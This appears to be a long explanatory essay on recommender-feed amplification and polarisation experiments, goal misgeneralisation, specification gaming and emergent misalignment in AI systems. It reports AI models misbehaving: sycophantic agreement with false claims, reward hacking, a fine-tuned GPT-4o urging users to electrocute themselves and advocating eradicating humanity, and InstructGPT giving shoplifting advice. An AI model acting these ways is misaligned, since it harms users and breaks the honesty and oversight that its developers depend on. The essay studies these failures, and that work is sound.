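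Some of the best evidence on amplification comes from Twitter, now X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The tweets from followed accounts served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

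The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with followed accounts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
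| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the feed's choices slightly better overall, but they liked its political choices less than the tweets they would otherwise have seen. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. So, at least for politics, the feed favored what held people's attention over what they said they wanted, a gap between proxy and goal that Goodhart's law would lead us to expect.

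The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, but hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side were removed. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement feed, so a larger pool might give a better result.

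Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a later study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2026. They asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds against the answers. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them, and the feed counts an angry reply as interest.

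Several of the same researchers also tried ranking feeds by values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let X users choose which values to promote, then re-ranked their feeds. They compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06, so only about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order. But a ranking based purely on values would probably differ from almost any other sensible ranking, so the low figure is only weak evidence that engagement ranking works against people's values.

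Amplification can happen without planning, and it can build on itself. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which hundreds of people, one after another, chose news articles from a ranked list. Each person could click on an article and also highlight it, which stood for liking or sharing. The ranking rule just added up points. At its strongest setting, a click earned an article 1 point, and a click with a highlight earned 101.

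People with extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they favoured rose up the list, where moderate people on the same side saw and clicked on them. A ranking that rewarded highlights and gave each political side its own list led people to choose more extreme and polarised news than a ranking that counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list. This could happen without the moderates changing their views, because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. The study covered what people read, not whether it changed their minds.

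Amplification is the best supported of the three claims. Milli and colleagues cite a separate audit of Twitter from the same year that found that the algorithm favoured emotional tweets. But nearly all of this field evidence comes from one platform, and a ranking formula can change within weeks.

### Whether the posts change people's attitudes

The readers in Milli's study felt worse about the other side just after reading the feed's tweets, but that reaction may fade within hours. To find out whether ranking has lasting effects, researchers have changed people's feeds for days or months and then asked about their politics. Many of these studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and then subtracting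 one rating from the other.

Observing users without changing their feeds can mislead researchers about the effects of recommendations. Milli and colleagues note later research which found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many had gone looking for such videos, whereas many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

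Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They switched some people to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and also tested showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or no political advertising. These changes greatly altered what people saw, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them had a detectable effect on polarisation. A study of X (Gauthier and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. It had mixed results for political opinions and found no change in affective polarisation.

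More targeted changes have had an effect. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds on X without the company's help. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down the feed for ten days reduced affective polarisation by about 2 points on the thermometer scale, and moving them up increased it. A chronological feed, by contrast, changes many things at once and still includes hostile posts from the accounts a person follows. That may explain why the broader experiments found no effect, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

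Stray and colleagues used the same technique on a larger scale. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. Everyone else got one of five alternatives, which the researchers had partly chosen through a competition:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion
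- doing this and also moving down insults and outrage
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party
- replacing them with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats
- adding news from reliable and politically varied sources

On average, the five new rankings reduced the study's index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person in the middle of the range down to about the 49th percentile. The gap between the parties on the thermometer shrank by about 1.5 points. According to the study, the average gap in America has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction was equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. The reduction in the index was 0.042 standard deviations for the ranking that also moved outrage down and 0.044 for the one that added news. The estimates for the other three were also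 reductions, but they were not statistically significant.

The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level, the level the polarisation result reached. The polarisation result is more believable than it would be on that basis alone, because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction and the thermometer change was close to Piccardi's. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

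Changing a whole platform might have a larger effect than these experiments found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Participants were also reading posts whose writers were still writing for the old rankings. If a platform rewarded less hostile posts for everybody, politicians and journalists might write differently, which none of these experiments could measure.

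This evidence modestly supports the premise that exposure changes people. Deliberate changes to what people see can slightly shift their feelings about political opponents over ten days or several months. The evidence doesn't establish that engagement feeds made people hostile in the first place, let alone that any feed did so because it had learned that hostile people click more.

The result on X goes against a simple version of Russell's story. If divisive posts were the best way to keep people on a platform, replacing them should have reduced the time people spent there. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but it rose by about 19 seconds a day on X. X's own ranking was therefore not keeping users on the platform as long as it could have, and a feed could be less divisive and still keep them longer.

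### Whether users become more predictable

None of these field experiments measured whether feeds make people easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and the experiments since then have mostly been about politics and well-being.

Russell describes users becoming both more predictable and more likely to click, but users can become more predictable without clicking more. In the worked example, both increase, and guesses about whether the user will click are right half the time before the shift and 80% of the time after it. A user who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable but adds no clicks, so a feed that maximises clicks gains from predictability only when it leads to more of them. In Krueger's toy news feed, users always clicked on something and the researchers scored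 the feed on the accuracy of its predictions, so more predictable users directly improved its score.

Better predictions over time wouldn't show that a platform had changed its users, because predictions would improve anyway as it collected a longer history for each user. A fair test would randomly assign people to an engagement feed or to one that ignores engagement for several months. Researchers would then show both groups the same new items and predict their clicks using the same amount of data on each person. If the people from the engagement feed were easier to predict, or clicked more, the feed would have changed them in the way Russell describes. Repeating the test with a feed that plans and one that only predicts the next click would show whether planning made the difference.

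Carroll and colleagues propose a way to predict changes in users' preferences before a feed launches. They train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, then use it to estimate how preferences would develop under a new policy. In their simulation, the model correctly rated the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, but it underestimated the harm of the unpenalised ones. To work on real people, the method would need an accurate account of how preferences lead to choices, and records from a wide variety of feeds. The platforms probably have such records, but few outsiders do.

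## Goal misgeneralisation: correct feedback, wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its feedback is correct. This differs from a feed that ranks posts by clicks, which can go wrong because clicks are a poor measure of what people want. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the game, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

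The reward was exactly what the researchers intended. But during training the coin was always on the right, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward and nothing favoured the coin. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback in training was correct.

### Why several goals fit the same training data

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a simple program that learns to book flights for a user called Alice. The program scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past bookings, then books whichever new flight scores highest.

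Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The program finds +1, −5 and +2, which also reproduce both of her past bookings. The last two rows of the table add a new choice where the two sets of weights lead to different bookings.

| Occasion | Flight | Alice's weights | Program's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First booking | Direct, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
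| | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking | Direct, night, cost 8 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| | One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| | One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| New choice | Direct, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| | Direct, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the program would book the expensive night flight. Her two past bookings were accurate feedback. The only direct flight left at night each time, so the program had no evidence of what she would do when she could fly direct by day.

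Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of failure. The training situations must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, because otherwise the system memorises a sequence of moves and stops working in new situations. There must also be another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet in realistic tasks. Which goal the system learns then depends mostly on its inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. It also depends partly on the parameters' random starting values.

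A system is more likely to learn a substitute goal if that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one, or if the system can achieve it more often. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

Their "keys and chests" experiment shows how an agent can learn to treat a frequent step towards its reward as a goal in itself. An agent in a maze collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed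 how many keys it was carrying.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designers intended, since the training reward fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well.

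In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Agents that had learned to seek one object and then another often kept some preference for the first object's features, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The experiments used toy mazes, but chat models also go through several stages of training, so a developer who checks only the last stage may miss part of the cause of a wrong goal.

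### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of what a system does. One treats it as an agent, which acts to achieve some objective. The other treats it as a device, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. For a recorded sequence of behaviour τ, the two explanations have the probabilities

- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ given objective R) × (prior probability of R)
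- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ given rule d) × (prior probability of d)

where the sums run over all the objectives and all the rules under consideration. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ), on average, for its behaviour there.

The researchers calculated these probabilities for policies on a small grid. One policy reliably went to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. Another had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and the method gave it a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for every possible objective.

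Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, with or without a reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the new setting:

- the model's capabilities include those it needs for the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

A model is capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without further tuning. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional.

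The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose the CoinRun agent could not detect a coin in the middle of a level, and a short period of training could not change that. Under Langosco's definition, its run to the wall would still be goal misgeneralisation, because the reward is low and the behaviour looks purposeful. Under Shah's definition, the agent would lack the ability to do what the designers wanted, so the run would be a capability failure.

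### A misleading partner and some needless questions

Shah and colleagues found a case of goal misgeneralisation in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moved around a 3D world and had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it was not given at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. Training often included a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner was a good strategy.

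The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, lost more and more reward, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. Its inputs included the reward it had received so far, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This incapacity did much less damage, because doing nothing earns about zero reward.

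A language model can make the same kind of error without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each example, a user asked for the value of an expression such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the sum only after the user answered. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but every example contained at least one question, so the examples fitted "ask something, then answer" as well as the intended rule.

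Shah and colleagues' last case is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. They suggest that its training contained few harmful requests, so "give an informative answer" earned as much approval as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But they call this only a possible example, because OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If those raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralisation. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters would have disagreed about such answers.

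Researchers designed most of the known examples of goal misgeneralisation to produce the failure, so these examples show that it can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

### Telling three failures apart

Given the doubt about InstructGPT, a useful check is to score the bad behaviour on the measure used in training. Specification gaming, where a system meets its measure but misses the aim, scores high, while goal misgeneralisation scores low. The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners beat human players on points, whereas the CoinRun agent got nothing for running past the coin.

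| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the feedback right? | No | Yes, but it fitted several goals | Possibly |
| Is the system competent when it fails? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the failure score well on the training measure? | Yes | No | No |
| Example | Boat circling for points | Agent running past the coin | Agent stuck when its view is upside down |
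| What would fix it? | A better measure | Training situations where the goals conflict | More practice or a more capable model |

Sycophancy is hard to classify because it can fit any of the categories. When a model agrees with a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false, the cause is incapacity. But the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave up correct answers as soon as the user expressed doubt, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

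If raters prefer flattery to the truth, a flattering model is gaming its specification. The thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's reward probably encouraged this. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, could occur even if raters always judged correctly. If nearly all the users in the training data happened to be right, agreeing with the user and telling the truth would receive almost the same reward. A model that learned to agree would then go wrong with users who were mistaken.

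The evidence suggests that faulty rewards explain only some of the cases in which a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured such agreement on a minority of prompts, and there the reward itself is wrong. On the other prompts, a model that still agrees scores badly on its own reward.

The same sycophantic answer can involve both goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming, because RLHF trains both a reward model and a chat model. If raters favour agreement mostly when the user is right, as they often did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, a reward model that learns to favour agreement in general has misgeneralised. The chat model then games its specification by agreeing with falsehoods to get high scores. Training the reward model on comparisons where the rater knows the user is wrong would help with both problems, but it would do nothing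 about sycophancy that a model picks up from example answers in fine-tuning.

### Language models that generalise too widely

Recent work on language models has concentrated on a related effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers have since produced the same effect with incorrect advice and with reward hacking, including in a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

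Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The code alone therefore does not explain the effect.

Emergent misalignment fits the definitions of goal misgeneralisation poorly, although *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists the two together as kinds of unintended generalisation. Training on insecure code is bad feedback for anyone who wants a helpful assistant. It counts as correct feedback only if the intended objective was to write insecure code and otherwise behave normally. It is also hard to say what other goal the model pursues, since only some of its answers are harmful, and in different ways. Langosco's definition also requires a reward, which fine-tuning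 on examples doesn't supply. When reward hacking spreads into wider misbehaviour, there is a reward, but it was faulty from the start, so that case begins as specification gaming and the resulting habits then generalise.

Researchers disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads. One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious character, or persona, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence for this from experiments on a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

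Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If fine-tuning had changed the model's whole character, the harmfulness should not fade with distance like this, and models that the researchers only prompted to act as an evil character showed no such pattern. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each model. Still, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict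 how well it would behave afterwards.

Format also affected misalignment, which fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so researchers can't use the existing results to choose between them.

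The effect also varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture. The models trained on insecure code became more discriminatory on the wider test, but their average misalignment rate on the eight questions Betley's team used rounded to zero. Each combination had only one training run.

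Two other experiments fit the definitions more closely. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, but the model learned to choose by position, much as the CoinRun agent learned to head for the right-hand wall instead of the coin.

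In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalisation failure in a small model. They used two identical sets of questions, one labelled A and the other B, and fine-tuned the model on example replies from two invented characters. "Alice" answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct answers to A questions. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.

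The expected reward of such a mixture is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of replying as Alice and as Bob, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards each earns on the training questions. Training raises the probability of whichever earns more. How either behaves on B questions does not enter the sum.

Since the questions were the same, the model had not lost the ability to answer them. In one variant, the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, and the same pattern appeared. This variant fits Shah's definition well, because a model can hardly be wrong so systematically without working out the right answer. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different.

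### Whether the goal exists only in the description

Observers say the CoinRun agent's goal is to move right. A sceptic could say this goal is only their description, and that the agent reacts to what is on the screen without aiming at anything. Langosco and colleagues note that other descriptions, such as "head for a tall wall", fit the original test just as well.

Shah and colleagues accept much of this. They say that their definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal". They take inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They also apply the idea to image classifiers. One program for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and they suggest that we can interpret its goal as detecting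 rulers. Here the word "goal" seems to add nothing to saying that the program relied on the wrong feature.

A description of a system's goal is more useful when it predicts what the system will do next. To test whether the CoinRun agent's goal was "move right" or "head for the wall", Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But its critic, a second component that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. No single goal explained both parts of the system, since the agent's movements fit "move right" while the critic's estimates fit "head for the wall".

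In a broader test of prediction, Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the agents' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do for human choices. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the other pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents' choices to be so consistent. This is good evidence that describing the agents as having preferences can be accurate and useful. It doesn't show that the agents stored a goal, because a network that responded more strongly to familiar shapes could produce the same ranking.

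If failures are erratic, a goal will not predict them at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how erratic they are by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, all from variance. The first model errs in the same direction every time, as a system with the wrong goal would, while the second model's errors have no consistent direction.

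Hägele and colleagues gave models the same science questions, coding tasks and safety tests many times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between their answers. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

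Hägele and colleagues' result weakens the assumption that a capable system that fails must be pursuing a goal. But most of their tasks had a known right answer, and none was designed to separate an intended goal from a substitute, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent's error would be nearly all bias. They also believe their tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification, and worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is poor. The leading models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025.

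The objection therefore holds against the claim that these experiments reveal a goal inside the machine, but the failure is still real. The agent with the misleading partner lost far more reward than one moving at random because it kept following that partner, whether or not anything inside it represented following as a goal.

### More varied training, and its limits

The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal conflicts with other goals the agent might learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average from those 2%, so even a small difference in reward can affect which goal an agent learns. Shah and colleagues repeated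 the experiment with coins placed only in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

However, the exceptions have to be clear enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

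Developers also have to think of the right thing to vary. Moving a coin is easy once someone has seen the agent run past it, but many features of the world stay the same throughout training, and nobody can list them all. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life, which mostly meant booking restaurants. Nothing in its training data would lead it to distinguish "book a restaurant" from "arrange what Alice would like". During the pandemic it might keep booking tables, even if it had information that she now preferred video calls.

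Training on new situations as they arise may not solve the problem either. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its results for that year, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its results for 2027. They designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment proves only that such a failure is possible.

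Varied training data helps only if the feedback is correct across all of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made broad misalignment worse. A model could learn many different lessons from narrow data, and variety rules out those that are too narrow, whether the lesson that remains is good or bad.

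Another approach is to keep every goal that fits the data and ask a person when those goals lead to different choices. The flight program could keep both sets of weights and, since they rank different direct flights highest, let Alice choose. Shah and colleagues warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when every candidate goal leads to the same choice. With only two past bookings as data, many sets of weights would fit, and the program would ask Alice about most of her flights.

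## What it means for a system to understand what it is doing

When an agent runs past the coin that would have earned its reward, it is natural to say that it doesn't understand what it is doing. That phrase covers at least four things that a system may or may not represent:

- **the pattern**, a regularity in its data, such as which users click on which posts
- **the effects**, meaning what its outputs bring about
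- **the intention**, meaning what its designers or users wanted
- **the harm**, meaning that one of the effects is bad for somebody

Here, a system represents something if part of its internal state varies with that thing and its outputs depend on that part. A thermostat represents the temperature of a room but not the fuel bill. The definition doesn't require the system to have experiences. It also doesn't require the system to care about what it represents, since a con artist represents the harm to his victims and still defrauds them.

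### A model that linked asthma with survival

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that represented a pattern and nothing else on this list. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's probability of death. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

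One of the methods, which produced rules that people could read, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors consider asthma a serious extra danger, but the rule matched the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, adds that people with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and get to care sooner.

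A hospital that used this rule to choose whom to admit would have taken away the care that produced it. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die if they are sent home, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. (The first two figures are invented.) Nearly all the asthma patients in the records had intensive care, so an accurate model gives them a risk of about 5%, which is well below average. A hospital that trusts the model sends them home, and 20% of them die. In the notation of causal inference, the two quantities are

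- P(death | asthma) = 5%
- P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 20%

where "do" marks something the hospital brings about instead of merely observing. The model estimates the first, but the hospital needs the second. More records of the same kind would not help, because hardly any of the asthma patients in them went home.

Unlike the hospital software that predicted cost in place of need, the pneumonia models had the right label, since they predicted death and the doctors wanted to prevent it. Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had also received the usual care.

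The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers rejected the networks anyway. They knew how to remove the asthma pattern, for instance by leaving asthma out of the data, but they had no way of finding out what other such patterns a network contained. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

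Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model that people can read. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + Σ f(feature) + Σ f(pair of features)

Doctors can view each f as a graph. The new model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843), and it found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement also got a lower risk, which suggests that doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy. An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting its graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

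The model could not have made this repair itself. None of its 46 features, which included age, heart rate and laboratory results, recorded intensive care, so the model could not compare a patient's chances with and without that care. The model also did not represent death as bad. Deaths were recorded as a column of ones and zeros, and training would have produced the same parameters if the same column had recorded something good.

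### What would count as evidence

People can easily see what the pneumonia model lacks because they can read all of it. For most systems, researchers have to use tests to infer what the system represents.

| Does the system represent… | A test |
|---|---|
| the pattern? | Give it new examples without the accidental clues in the old ones |
| the effects? | Change what an output leads to, and see whether its choices change without retraining |
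| the intention? | Create a conflict between the measure and the intention, and ask which option the designers wanted |
| the harm? | Keep the task the same but change whether anyone gets hurt |

A system can score well on a reasoning test without doing the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. In each question it had to pick which of two statements fitted an argument, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Other researchers discovered that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer, and that BERT had learned this pattern instead of the one the test's designers had in mind. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped,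 BERT did about as well as random guessing.

Testing whether a system understands its effects requires intervention. A feed trained by Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate of the later clicks from each choice. If users stop acquiring a taste for provocative posts, the feed keeps showing those posts until it has received fewer clicks than it estimated often enough to lower its estimates. A system with a model of how posts change people could work out a new policy as soon as someone corrected that model. Researchers can also ask counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the feed had shown something else. Mitchell and Krakauer list counterfactual reasoning and active intervention among the abilities that causal knowledge gives people. They compare the growth of human understanding to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity. Epicycles can predict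 where a planet will appear in the sky, but not what would happen if something knocked it off course.

A third kind of evidence comes from inside the system. Researchers look for internal activity that varies with, say, whether a statement is true. A network may contain information it never uses, so they also alter the activity and check whether the output changes as expected.

No single test does much to settle whether a system understands what it is doing. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests for failures as well as successes in different dimensions of understanding.

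### Searle's room and Dennett's cuckoo

No result from these tests would refute the best-known argument against machine understanding. Searle (1980) made that argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about simple stories literally understood them. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it.

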